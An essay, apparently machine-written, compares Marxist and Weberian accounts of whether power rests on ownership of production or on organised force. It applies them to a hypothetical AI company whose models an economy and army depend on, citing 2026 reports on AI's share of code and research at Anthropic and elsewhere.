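# Ownership or Organised Force: Marxist and Weberian Accounts of Power Applied to Advanced AI

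## What it means to ask where power mainly lies

Marxists and the followers of the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) have argued for over a century about what power over other people rests on. Marxists trace it mainly to ownership of the things a society produces with, such as land, factories and machines. Weberians answer that command of armies, police and government offices is a basis of power independent of ownership. When the two theories took shape, factories, armies and offices all needed many people to run them. The argument is open again because artificial intelligence (AI) may change that.

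Suppose one company owns the AI systems that a country's economy and army depend on, and the government has the soldiers. Nobody has yet faced this case in full, though Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has already been in dispute with its own government. Who rules in such a case? The managers could threaten to switch the systems off, and the government could send soldiers to the data centre. The managers might reply that soldiers cannot operate the systems, and a general might reply that the engineers will operate them if a soldier tells them to. The two sides could argue like this for a long time, because "who rules?" combines several questions.

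### Power and domination

Weber (1922) defined power (*Macht*) in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance, "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests". Since the definition allows any basis, including money, weapons or skill at oratory, a Marxist who thinks the basis is nearly always property can accept it.

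Domination, in the ordinary sense, is lasting power of some people over others. Weber used the German word for it, *Herrschaft*, more narrowly, to mean the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. In his example, a big bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but not yet domination, because it is only dictating the terms of a bargain. Domination begins when the big bank's managers can give the others orders, expect them to obey whatever the orders contain, and supervise the result. Weber admitted that the line is blurred in practice and that many steps lie between owing money and debt slavery. He also counted the employer's authority over workers as domination. A worker signs the contract freely but then takes orders on the factory floor, and Weber considered this subjection to authority, just as military discipline is.

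The company in the puzzle therefore has power over government ministers if it can charge them whatever it likes, whereas it dominates them if they carry out its instructions because the company issued them.

Weber added that ruling a considerable number of people normally takes a staff, a definite group the ruler can rely on to carry out commands. Members of a staff may obey from habit, affection, self-interest or conviction. Weber thought these motives, even together, were too weak a foundation for a stable system, which normally also needs its members to believe that the ruler has a right to command. AI puts this condition in doubt because software carries out orders without holding such a belief or being paid.

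In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) distinguishes "power to" (what someone is able to do) from "power over" (the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not). A company that sells a capable AI model gives its customers more power to do things, and may gain power over them if they can no longer manage without the model. Lazar measures power over people by how much the holder can do to them, how much of their lives it affects, and how many people are subject to it. When an automated system stands between the parties, he attributes the power to whoever effectively controls the system. If the system acts at a speed and scale that its designers and users cannot effectively control, it may itself exercise power, in which case neither the managers nor the generals in the puzzle would rule.

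Lazar holds that only agents have power and treats social structures as conditions that give some agents power over others. Marxists tend to give structures a larger role. A worker without property has to take some job, whoever the employers are, and on the Marxist view that necessity is itself part of how owners dominate as a class.

The means of production are the land, machines and materials with which people make goods and provide services, and they now include chips and AI models. The relations of production concern who effectively controls those things and the people who work with them. Organised force means armies, police and other bodies that can coerce on command, together with their weapons. Rulers also need means of administration, which are the offices, records, money and equipment through which their orders reach people. Weber defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly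 of legitimate force, so in his scheme organised force and the means of administration normally go together.

It was easier to separate the means of production from organised force when factories used looms and armies used cannons. An AI model that schedules deliveries and also sorts drone footage for an army is both a means of production and a part of organised force, and the same company may own it in both roles.

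### Four meanings of "primary"

When someone claims that ownership, or force, is the primary basis of power, the claim can mean at least four things:

- Historical priority, or which basis came first. After 1066 the Normans took English land by arms, and only then lived from it as landlords.
- Dependence, or which basis needs the other in order to exist. An army that nobody feeds falls apart within weeks.
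- Convertibility, or which basis turns more easily into the other. Venice turned the profits of trade into soldiers by hiring mercenaries.
- Victory in open conflict, or which side gets its way when owners and armed bodies fight it out. In 1938 the Mexican government took over the property of foreign oil companies, and the owners could not stop it.

Much of the disagreement between Marxists and Weberians arises because they are answering different questions on this list. A Marxist who calls production primary usually means that armed force depends on it, since soldiers need food, boots and shells, which somebody has to produce under some arrangement of ownership. A Weberian who objects that soldiers can seize the boot factory is talking about conflict, so both can be right about the same country at the same time.

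An example from Weber shows how much the answer can depend on the test used. A Bedouin chief levies contributions on the caravans that pass his stronghold. He depends on them completely, since without trade he has no income, yet the merchants pay because his followers can make them. Trade is primary if the test is what the chief depends on, but force is primary if the test is who prevails when he and the merchants conflict. The chief's dependence on the merchants does not show that they rule him.

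Convertibility is just as hard to apply, because money can be turned into force and force into money. The republic of Milan hired the mercenary captain Francesco Sforza in the 1440s, and in 1450 he used his force to make himself duke and take control of the city's revenues. The answer depends on the rate of exchange, which varies with the period and the technology. Historical priority is probably the least decisive of the four, since what began an arrangement need not be what sustains it now.

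The puzzle about the company looks different under each heading. States had armies long before anyone had an AI company, but little follows from that. The state and the company depend on each other, since the army cannot operate without the models and the company relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on police to keep intruders out of its buildings. As for conversion, the company can hire guards but would struggle to raise an army quickly, and the government can seize a building more easily than the skill to run what is inside. The outcome of an open fight may depend on whether the shutdown takes effect before the soldiers arrive. These differences are some reason to be suspicious of a general theory of power that gives the same answer under every heading.

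### Compute, model weights and AGI

Compute is the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the work people do.

The difference between compute and weights matters to the dispute. Weights are a file that a thief can copy without the owner losing it. Compute is hardware at a fixed site, supplied by a power line, and troops can surround it.

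### How much work AI does now

The puzzle assumes a whole economy that runs on AI. Estimates of how near that is vary widely by source, and the most dramatic come from the companies that sell AI.

AI has gone furthest in the software trade. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October in order to sell shares to the public. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic states in the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Infobae points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", does not say how much of this code goes into use without human changes, and concedes that outsiders have not verified several of its operating figures.

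Other companies publish similar figures. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code, according to EconoTimes's *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The Russian company Yandex claims 90% of new lines for November 2026, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*. The only broader figure is older and lower. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, according to EconoTimes.

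Anthropic has also disclosed a figure that a Marxist would find more significant than any count of code. Business Standard reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that in April 2026 the value of the company's own use of Claude first exceeded its monthly spending on staff. The comparison overstates Claude's use relative to staff costs, because Anthropic values that use at the prices it charges customers, which need not match what the computing costs, and leaves payment in shares out of staff spending. The company's workforce also did not shrink, and grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

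Research is harder to measure than code. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, and Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any of the measured work. Anthropic also reported these figures itself and used its own product to do the grading.

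One outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but calls that estimate very uncertain. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Staff still use the models mostly as assistants. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding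 that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers go faster.

The Anthropic figures show a smaller effect from AI when they measure results rather than activity. Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions. In informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, employees guessed that AI made them about twelve times as productive. The company's measured pace of progress roughly doubled. That is still a large increase, but it would be a serious mistake to read "90% of the code" as "90% of the work".

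AI use has risen much less steeply outside the laboratories. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks some 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 24.6% of employer firms did so in the period ending 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025. The Bureau then reworded the question to ask about "Super Intelligence", because of an executive order, and the next two rounds gave 24.2% and 25.0%. These figures are also self-reported, and a yes could mean that one clerk uses a chatbot or that a company has handed whole departments over to software.

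An earlier change of wording had a larger effect. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, compares the answers of firms with at least 250 employees. In September 2025 around 12% said yes to this narrow question, and by February 2026 around 30% said yes to the broader question that replaced it. The narrow question was better suited to an argument about the means of production, because it covered only AI used in production.

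Estimates of AI use also depend on what is counted. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share of firms using AI around the turn of 2026 at 18%, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. About 55% of workers say they use AI on the job, according to Census data in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026 at more than half. That figure apparently comes from customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, who are unlikely to be typical of American businesses.

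These percentages measure users, payments or lines of code, not the share of a country's work that AI performs, and the business surveys leave out armies and ministries. In the puzzle's country, production and defence would stop without one company's models. The closest present-day case is the engineering departments of a few AI developers, and even there people direct and review the work.

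## The Marxist account: power rests on owning production

Marxists would expect the owners of that one company to rule the country, or at least to set limits on what its government can do. Their reasons appear in *Anti-Dühring* (1877–78), by Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels. Eugen Dühring, a Berlin lecturer with a following among German socialists, taught in the 1870s that political force came first in history and that economic dependence was merely one of its effects. Engels set out to show that Dühring had this backwards.

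### Engels against Dühring

Dühring illustrated his thesis with Robinson Crusoe, who in his telling enslaves Friday "sword in hand". He believed that property began with such acts and that wage labour was a softened form of the same servitude. If he was right, we can identify who rules by finding out who holds the weapons.

Engels argued that the economic side of power is more fundamental than force. His example was Crusoe, who enslaves Friday to make him work, so force is only the means and economic advantage is the aim. This is a poor argument, because you can't tell what someone's power rests on from their motive for using it. A bank robber wants money, but he has power over the cashier because he has a gun.

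Engels's argument is stronger on the conditions that slavery requires. Crusoe cannot use Friday as a slave unless he can give him tools and materials to work with and food to live on, and he gains nothing unless Friday produces more than he eats. Engels thought this explained why early peoples killed their prisoners of war and later ones enslaved them. The victors held the weapons in both periods, but only in the later one could a prisoner's work yield a surplus. Engels overstated the point when he argued that slavery in the United States had rested far less on force than on the English cotton industry, and had died out by itself where it was unprofitable. Slavery was profitable in the cotton states, and it ended there because the Union army won the Civil War, twelve years before Engels was writing.

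Engels also argued that force depends on the production of arms, and therefore on production in general, because weapons have to be made and whoever makes the better ones wins. If Crusoe can get a sword, Friday may one day get a loaded revolver and make Crusoe do the work. Engels's historical example was gunpowder. Making firearms took industry and money, and the townspeople of late medieval Europe had both. Their cannon broke the walls of the nobles' castles, their bullets went through the knights' armour, and the nobility lost its supremacy.

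Engels's example from his own day was the armoured warship. Within twenty years, it had developed from a wooden sailing vessel with an auxiliary engine into a steamer of 8,000 tons or more, with iron plates up to two feet thick. England had built all of Turkey's armoured ships and most of Germany's. Only three steelworks in Europe could make the heaviest guns, two in England and one, Krupp, in Germany. Engels added that the engineer now mattered far more on board than the captain.

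All this shows that force depends on industry, but not that it depends on the people who own industry, and the Marxist case needs both. Woolwich, one of the two English gun works on Engels's list, was the British government's arsenal. The engineer on the warship may have mattered more than the captain, but he still took the captain's orders. The English shipyards built Turkey's navy but did not govern Turkey. A Marxist could answer that European lenders came close to governing it. The Ottoman government defaulted on its debts in the 1870s, and from 1881 its creditors ran an administration that collected some of its taxes.

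Engels also argued that because the ruled have always far outnumbered their rulers, they have always had the greater physical force, so something besides force must explain why they stay ruled. But a small group that acts together can defeat a large crowd that cannot, as Weberians emphasize. Engels looked for the explanation in the useful work that rulers do. Early communities entrusted a few people with settling disputes and looking after the water supply. As the communities grew and came into conflict with their neighbours, these offices became harder to do without, their holders passed them on to their children, and the servant slowly became the lord. He thought Persian and Indian despots knew that, above all, they had to keep the irrigation working. The story is plausible, but its first rulers hold power through an office rather than ownership, and a Weberian could accept most of it.

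Engels's argument from conscription is more of a forecast. After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the continental powers moved towards universal military service on the Prussian model. Engels expected this to ruin them financially while teaching the whole people to use weapons. Once workers and peasants had a will of their own, the princes' armies would become armies of the people, and the military machine would stop working. He was partly right. In 1914 conscripts went to war as ordered almost everywhere, but the Petrograd garrison joined the crowd in 1917 and German sailors mutinied in 1918, and both monarchies fell. He also assumed that wars would keep needing masses of infantry, because he believed rifles and field guns were already so advanced that no revolutionary improvement was possible.

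The arguments from numbers and from conscription both depend on soldiers being people. The many can overpower the few only if the few have to rely on some of the many to fight for them, and an army can refuse to work only if its soldiers might refuse. Neither argument applies to an army of machines, but the argument about the sword still does, because somebody has to make the machines.

Finally, Engels argued that conquerors from a poorer society usually have to adapt to the more advanced economy they take over, and often end up speaking the language of the people they defeated. He allowed for exceptions, such as the Christian rulers of formerly Moorish Spain, who let most of the irrigation works fall into ruin. But a conqueror can adapt and still rule. The Manchus conquered China in the seventeenth century, took over its tax system and its examinations for officials, and stayed on the throne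 until 1912. Engels also claimed that a government always falls when it works against its own country's economic development. He cited the French Revolution and the tsar, who could not maintain his enormous army without borrowing from Western Europe. The tsar's dynasty went on borrowing and ruling for another forty years, but Engels had set no time limit, which makes his claim hard to refute.

Engels has the stronger case on dependence, one of the tests of primacy set out earlier, because armies cannot do without production. He says much less about who prevails when the people with the weapons and the people with the property want different things.

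### Mute compulsion

Dühring thought that wage labour must rest on force because slavery does. The better Marxist answer to him comes from Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867). Unlike a slave, who works because the master may have him beaten, a mill worker can quit whenever she likes. Marx explained that she comes to work anyway because she has no land or machines with which to produce what she needs to live. She has to buy it, and all she has to sell is her capacity to work. She can turn down any particular employer but not all of them. Unemployed people who would gladly take her place hold her wages down, and workers who grow up under this arrangement come to regard it as a law of nature.

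Marx called this *stummer Zwang*. The older English translation renders it as "the dull compulsion of economic relations", and recent writers prefer "mute compulsion". Marx added that the powerful still use direct force on workers, but only exceptionally. Usually they can rely on workers' dependence on capital.

This is a cheap and reliable way to get people to work. A slaveholder whose guards desert may lose his workforce overnight, but a mill owner without guards can still find people waiting at the gates in the morning. An observer who looks for power only in open conflict will miss this kind, because no one has threatened anyone.

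In *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, the Danish philosopher Søren Mau (2021) argues that economic power is a distinct form of power, which neither violence nor ideology can explain. Most writers on the left had tried to explain power with only those two, according to a review of the book in Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century (2023). Violence and ideology act on a person directly, while economic power, as Mau defines it in Spectre's *On the Economic Power of Capital* (2023), works on the person's surroundings, so that they have to act in a certain way to get by. Mau does not think economic power makes the other two unnecessary, and Westgard Cruice (2023) describes all three as intertwined in Mau's theory.

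Mau goes further than most Marxists by holding that this power binds capitalists as well, as Jacobin's *Capitalism Makes Everyone Bend to Its Will, Rich and Poor Alike* (2023) reports. A factory owner who pays double the going wage out of kindness may lose his customers to a rival who does not. This fits badly with Weber's definition of power as somebody carrying out their will, because nobody's will prevails when competition forces wages down in a whole industry. An employer who can dismiss a worker does have power over her in Weber's sense, and he has it because of the market, but it seems clearer to call the market's pressure on him a constraint. The part of Mau's theory that matters for the question of who rules is the advantage this pressure gives people with property over people without it.

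Mute compulsion works only when workers lack property and employers want to hire them. People whom nobody will employ also lack property, but no one gets any work out of them, and they cannot hurt an owner by going on strike. A large enough advance in automation would therefore change this part of the Marxist account more than any other.

Owning production also gives power only if someone keeps non-owners from taking what they need. Ellen Meiksins Wood, in *The separation of the economic and the political in capitalism* (1981), gives the clearest Marxist account of who does this. A feudal lord collected rent through his own court and armed men, so he controlled both the land and the force. A capitalist needs no soldiers of his own, because workers accept his terms out of economic need and the state protects property in general, usually without involving itself in his particular factory. Wood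 describes this as a separation between the "moment" of coercion and the "moment" of appropriation. She thinks it protects owners because it turns disputes about who controls production into disputes about wages.

Wood accepts that private property ultimately needs the state's force behind it. She still puts production first, because soldiers, officials and the rest of the ruling structure live on what workers produce beyond their own needs. This is again an argument from dependence, but in her own account the dependence is mutual. Her history also explains why the question of whether owners or armed men rule arises at all. It would hardly have come up in a feudal kingdom, where the barons were both the owners and the armed men.

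### How force made the propertyless class

Mute compulsion works on people without property, and Marx tried to explain how they came to have none. He argued that the people who worked the land had lost it, a process he called primitive accumulation. Economists of his day tended to attribute the difference in property to hard work and saving by some people and laziness by others.

Marx wrote that the great majority of people in fifteenth-century England were free peasant proprietors. Landowners drove large numbers of them off the land, and the state then punished them for vagrancy. Under a law of 1530, the authorities whipped and imprisoned able-bodied beggars. A later statute of Henry VIII added the loss of half an ear for a second vagrancy arrest and death for another offence. A law of 1547 made anyone who refused to work the slave of whoever denounced him. Parliament had set maximum wages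 since 1349. Under the Elizabethan Statute of Apprentices, an employer who paid more than the maximum faced ten days in prison, and a worker who accepted the higher wage faced twenty-one.

Marx wrote that colonies, public debt, heavy taxes and protective tariffs also used the power of the state to speed up the change from feudal to capitalist production. Liverpool had 15 ships in the slave trade in 1730 and 132 in 1792. The Bank of England began in 1694 by lending to the government at 8%, and the taxes that paid for such loans fell on peasants and artisans. Marx concluded that force is the midwife of every old society pregnant with a new one, and that it is "itself an economic power".

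Marx's history seems to support Dühring's view that economic power rests on force. Yet ten years after *Capital* appeared, Engels maintained that purely economic causes could explain the whole development of capitalism, without robbery, force or the state. The two positions are compatible, though only just. Engels was arguing that even perfectly fair exchange among small owners would in time have left a few people with the workshops and everyone else with nothing. Marx was describing what had happened in England, where people were dispossessed by force before fair exchange could have had that effect.

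A Marxist can defend the image of force as a midwife, who helps with the birth but does not conceive the child. Spain looted more silver from the Americas than anyone, yet it did not become the first industrial power. Force seems to have produced capitalism only where the countryside and the towns were ready for it. The English crown's record is also awkward for the opposing view. From 1489 Tudor governments passed laws against landowners who pulled down farmhouses and turned ploughland into pasture, but the landowners mostly carried on. Once the factories were running, employers lost interest in the old wage laws, and Parliament repealed them in 1813. By then, on Marx's account, the laws were absurd because the capitalist could regulate his factory by his own rules.

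Marx therefore gives up the claim that ownership came before force, at least for England. He keeps a claim about how capitalism runs once it exists, which matters more for deciding who rules today. But force is hard to confine to the past. If a state could once create a class without property, a state can presumably also take property from one class and give it to another. The American occupation did so in Japan after 1945, when it had the government buy out the landlords and sell their fields to the tenants. A Marxist will point out that Japan remained capitalist, but the landlords were finished as a class, and a victorious army had made that possible. Weber had by then applied the idea of separation from the means of production to soldiers who do not own their weapons, as well as to workers who do not own their tools.

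### Cohen on function and ownership

Marxists had always known that owners depend on law and police, and critics kept asking how the economy could be basic if it depended on them too. The Canadian-born philosopher G. A. Cohen offered the most careful reply, in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Jonathan Wolff (2011), in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, sets out the book's two main theses. The first is that human productive power tends to grow over time. The second is that the level of productive power explains a society's economic structure, which in turn explains its law and politics.

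Cohen called this kind of explanation functional. Biologists say that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. The fact that hollow bones would have this effect explains why birds have them. Cohen's general pattern is that if a type of institution would bring about a certain result, an institution of that type comes to exist. Property law, for example, exists because it protects the economic power of owners. The economy therefore explains the law, even though the law also affects the economy.

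A Marxist can explain organised force in the same way. The police do protect owners' position, and they exist in their present form because the present system of production requires that protection. On this account, owners' reliance on the police is not an objection to Marxism.

The difficulty for Cohen is identifying a mechanism. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster objected that Cohen had made history sound as if it were aiming at something, or as if some outside agency were steering it. Cohen replied that Darwin's biology uses functional explanation without supposing that nature has purposes. That is true, but in biology we know the mechanism. Birds with light bones are common because birds with heavier bones left fewer descendants. One plausible equivalent for societies is war, in which states with productive economies defeat states with unproductive ones. If that is the mechanism, economic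 structures survive because of what they contribute to armies, and the Marxist explanation depends on organised force.

Others doubted that the theory fit the historical record. Joshua Cohen, an American philosopher, pointed to long periods in which productive power declined, above all after the fall of Rome. Wood argued that G. A. Cohen had projected capitalism's constant drive to improve its technology onto all of history, and had hedged his thesis until no evidence could count against it. According to Wolff, G. A. Cohen said that he had been sure of the theory while writing the book, but that afterwards he no longer knew how to tell whether it was true, though he did not exactly think it false.

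Owners are also less secure in Cohen's theory than people often suppose. The theory makes technology the ultimate explanation, and owners rule only as long as their ownership suits technological development. If advanced AI developed faster under state ownership than under private companies, a follower of Cohen should expect the companies to lose control of it.

Cohen's distinction between legal rights and effective powers bears directly on data centres. Ownership is a legal right, so if an economic structure consists of who owns what, law is already part of the economy and the economy cannot explain it. The political philosopher John Plamenatz had pressed this objection, noting that a wage worker is by definition someone with the right to sell his labour, which a serf lacks. Cohen replied that one should describe the economic structure in terms of effective powers instead. If squatters occupy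 a farm and the police will not remove them, the landlord still has the legal right to the land, but the squatters have the power to use it. On his account, the relations of production concern such powers, and legal rights exist to make them secure. The sociologist Derek Sayer (1987) notes that other Marxists, such as Étienne Balibar, took a similar approach.

Cohen's definition solves the logical problem but somewhat weakens the Marxist position. If owning a factory in the economic sense means being able to decide what happens in it, then a general owns it if his troops hold the building and the staff follow his orders. A Weberian will say that the general's economic power rests on force, which Cohen has merely relabelled as ownership. A Marxist can reply that the general became powerful by taking control of production, and that his soldiers would have been much less useful to him with nothing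 to seize. The definition doesn't settle which of them is right, but Marxists who accept it can't argue that a company must be in charge because its name is on the deeds.

### Why governments heed owners

Marxists still have to explain why the people who command the police and the army so often do what suits owners, when most owners hold no public office. Two Marxists debated this in the *New Left Review* around 1970. Ralph Miliband, a political scientist in Britain, had documented how many ministers, senior officials, judges and generals came from the same families and schools as the heads of business. Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek theorist working in Paris, thought these ties were irrelevant because the state in a capitalist society would serve capital whoever staffed it. He argued that the state's function is to hold that society together, which sometimes means acting against particular firms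 for the good of the whole capitalist class. The state therefore needs some independence from capitalists, which he called relative autonomy.

The American sociologist Fred Block found both answers unsatisfactory. In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, a 1970s essay reprinted by the socialist magazine Jacobin, he asked what happens when a state abuses its relative autonomy. Someone has to rein it in. If capitalists do so by acting together on an understanding of their long-term class interests, the theory again treats the state as the tool of a ruling class. Block doubted that capitalists have this understanding. In his view, they know what is good for their own firms, while politicians and officials, whom he called state managers, run the country.

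State managers protect business interests because they depend on economic activity. They need tax revenue and loans, which shrink in a slump, and public support, which falls when people lose their jobs. In a capitalist economy, the level of activity depends largely on how much private owners decide to invest. Owners therefore have a veto over policy without having to coordinate, and this is the structural power of capital.

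Block traced how the veto works when a left-wing government wins an election and means to carry out its programme:

- Investors expect inflation, so speculators sell the currency.
- If the government presses on, businesses raise their prices to protect profits from higher wages. Exports suffer, money leaves the country and foreign lenders hold back.
- The government brings in controls on prices, imports and the movement of money. Each control threatens the plans of individual firms, which now stop investing at home.
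- Unemployment rises and goods run short, and the government's own voters begin to desert it.
- The government gives up its reforms, loses office or falls to a military coup.

No one has to conspire at any stage. Block had in mind several twentieth-century governments, including Salvador Allende's in Chile, which the army overthrew in 1973. He allowed that there was some plotting in such cases but thought it basically superfluous, because ordinary decisions about profit would have been enough. How well the record of capital flight supports his view is a separate question.

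The company in the puzzle would have a different kind of veto. In Block's account, many owners exercise the veto together without needing to intend it. A single firm that threatened to switch off its models would be making a deliberate political decision, and the government could name and arrest its managers. The threat would take effect much sooner than a fall in investment, but it would lack the anonymity that makes the structural power of capital so hard for a government to fight.

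Block argued that the veto fails in major wars and deep depressions. In a major war the government controls the movement of capital, military orders keep factories busy without private investment, and a business that disrupted the economy would look unpatriotic. In a deep depression investors have little left to withhold. Franklin Roosevelt took the United States off the gold standard in 1933, a step that would normally have sent money abroad, but owners had nowhere safer to put it. Block held that state managers want more power for its own sake. They enlarge their powers in such periods, and some of the new powers outlast the emergency.

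This is a lot of autonomy for a Marxist to allow the state. Theda Skocpol (1980), an American sociologist who also studied the New Deal, thought that even the newer Marxists gave too little weight to state and party organisations as independent causes. Block's sequence can end in a coup, and he insisted that the soldiers who carry it out are not a tool of the ruling class. They have their own interests and ideas about order, and once in power they may come into serious conflict with the owners whose confidence they have just restored.

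## The Weberian account: organised force is a basis of its own

Marxists have difficulty explaining soldiers who rescue a country's owning class and then quarrel with it. Weber's theory can accommodate them because it holds that people can gain or lose command of armed men without owning any factories. He gave his best-known statement of the theory in a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919, less than three months after a revolution brought down the German monarchy.

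### How princes dispossessed the nobility

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) argued that a state must be defined by its means, physical force, rather than by its purposes. His reason was that states have taken on almost every task, and every task they have performed has also been performed by others. States have run lotteries, for example, and a trading company once governed much of India. Weber quoted the Bolshevik Leon Trotsky as saying that every state is founded on force, and agreed with him. He therefore defined the modern state by its monopoly of legitimate force within a given territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state permits, which is why a bank guard needs a licence to carry a pistol.

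A definition cannot establish what power rests on, and Engels could have accepted this one. Weber's case for treating force as a separate basis depends more on his history of how rulers gained control of it.

Weber held that organised domination needs a staff who will carry out orders and the material implements of ruling, such as money, buildings, weapons and horses. He sorted states by who owns these implements. A medieval vassal paid for the courts and administration of his district himself, and brought his own equipment and provisions to war. A king who relied on such men had little hold over them except personal loyalty and the honour that came with the land he granted. Other rulers fed and armed their followers from their own granaries and armouries. Those followers might be slaves, household servants or, later, salaried officials, and they had no resources of their own to rely on if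 the ruler dismissed them.

Weber thought the modern state began when princes replaced men who supplied their own equipment with men who depended on the prince for it. In France, for example, Louis XIII ordered the demolition of fortified castles away from the frontiers in 1626. By the end of the process, no official owned the money he paid out or the guns he controlled. Weber called this a complete parallel to the way capitalists had dispossessed independent producers such as weavers, who also ended up working with equipment they did not own.

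Weber (1946), in *From Max Weber*, a posthumous selection, traced how the Prussian state slowly came to own its army's equipment. During the Thirty Years' War a soldier in Brandenburg still owned most of his equipment, such as his weapons, horse and clothes. In the standing army that followed, the company commander owned the equipment, and the state took full possession only after the peace of Tilsit in 1807. Until then a colonel was a kind of entrepreneur. His regiment was a business unit, and only the battalion was a fighting unit. Private capitalists had likewise raised and run most of the mercenary armies of Western Europe. An army that rents its AI models from a company has partly returned to this arrangement, because the state no longer owns everything it fights with.

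Marxists can accept much of Weber's explanation. He thought that war with machines makes central stores of weapons technically necessary, just as machinery in industry concentrates the means of production. For earlier periods, he stressed that rulers began to equip their own armies when too few citizens could afford to equip themselves. Both causes are economic, and the first is close to Engels's argument that force depends on the production of arms. Weber differs from Marxists in holding that, once the weapons and offices are in one place, whoever takes control of them gains power, whether or not they own the economy.

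Weber's example was the German revolution, whose leaders had taken over the state's staff and equipment and so had expropriated the expropriator. He told the students that whether the leaders could also take over the factories was a different question, because a capitalist firm follows different laws from a political administration. The factories stayed in private hands. A Marxist could say this shows that the owners were stronger than the government. But the new ministers had also come to terms with the army command, and troops and volunteer units had put down a rising in Berlin in the month of the lecture. The ministers had reason to fear both the owners and the armed forces, which were separate groups.

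Weber's Roman example goes further. Under the Republic, rich contractors collected taxes in the provinces and had enormous political influence. The emperors gave the work to officials, and Weber thought that this eliminated the contractors as a ruling group and ended ancient capitalism. His claim about capitalism is surely too strong, since trade in the empire flourished for another two centuries, but the claim about the contractors is enough for his purpose. A state with its own administration ended the political power of a propertied class without a rival class of owners having to overthrow it.

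### One kind of dispossession among several

The sociologists Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills, who selected and translated the essays in *From Max Weber*, generalised from these parallels in their introduction. They treated Marx's worker, who has lost the tools he works with, as one case in a series. The modern soldier does not own his weapons, the civil servant does not own the means of administration, and the scientist does not own the laboratory. Weber's example of the last was Justus von Liebig's chemistry laboratory at Giessen, which he considered the first big enterprise in research. On this reading, Marx mistook a dramatic special case for the general rule, which is that large organisations gather the equipment under one head and leave everyone else to work for a salary.

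If that is right, abolishing private property would not end domination. Weber expected socialism to hand the factories to the same officials who already held the weapons and the files. He wrote that, for the time being, the dictatorship of the official was advancing, not that of the worker. Soviet history largely bore him out. Some Marxists have replied that Soviet officials ruled because they controlled the means of production, which makes them owners in G. A. Cohen's sense of having effective power over what they own. That may be so, but they gained control of the factories by first gaining control of the state.

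A better Marxist reply is that the cases in the series are unequal. Soldiers, clerks and chemists all depend on food that other people produce. If the farm workers and mill hands stop work, everyone else must soon stop too, whereas a country can manage for years without new chemistry. This repeats the argument from dependence, and nothing in Weber refutes it. He was more interested in what an administration can do while its food supply continues.

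Weber thought a bureaucracy could do almost anything for almost anyone. Trained officials go on working after an enemy has occupied the country, provided the enemy replaces the people at the top. When Bismarck retired, he was surprised to find his former ministers running their departments as if nothing had happened. France had changed rulers many times since Napoleon, but each had taken over much the same apparatus, so in Weber's view coups had replaced revolutions. The top posts are therefore worth fighting for, regardless of what one owns. Officials are also hard to do without, because if they all stopped work there would be chaos, and the public could not quickly supply substitutes. But Weber doubted that a single official could exploit this, and compared the individual to a cog that cannot start or stop the machine.

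### Why force is not enough

Weber told his audience in Munich that force is the means specific to the state, though certainly not its normal or only means. Most of the time people obey because they fear punishment or hope for reward, and because they think the ruler has a right to command. Mao Zedong, a Marxist, said that political power grows out of the barrel of a gun. People sometimes attribute a similar view to Weber, but he did not hold it.

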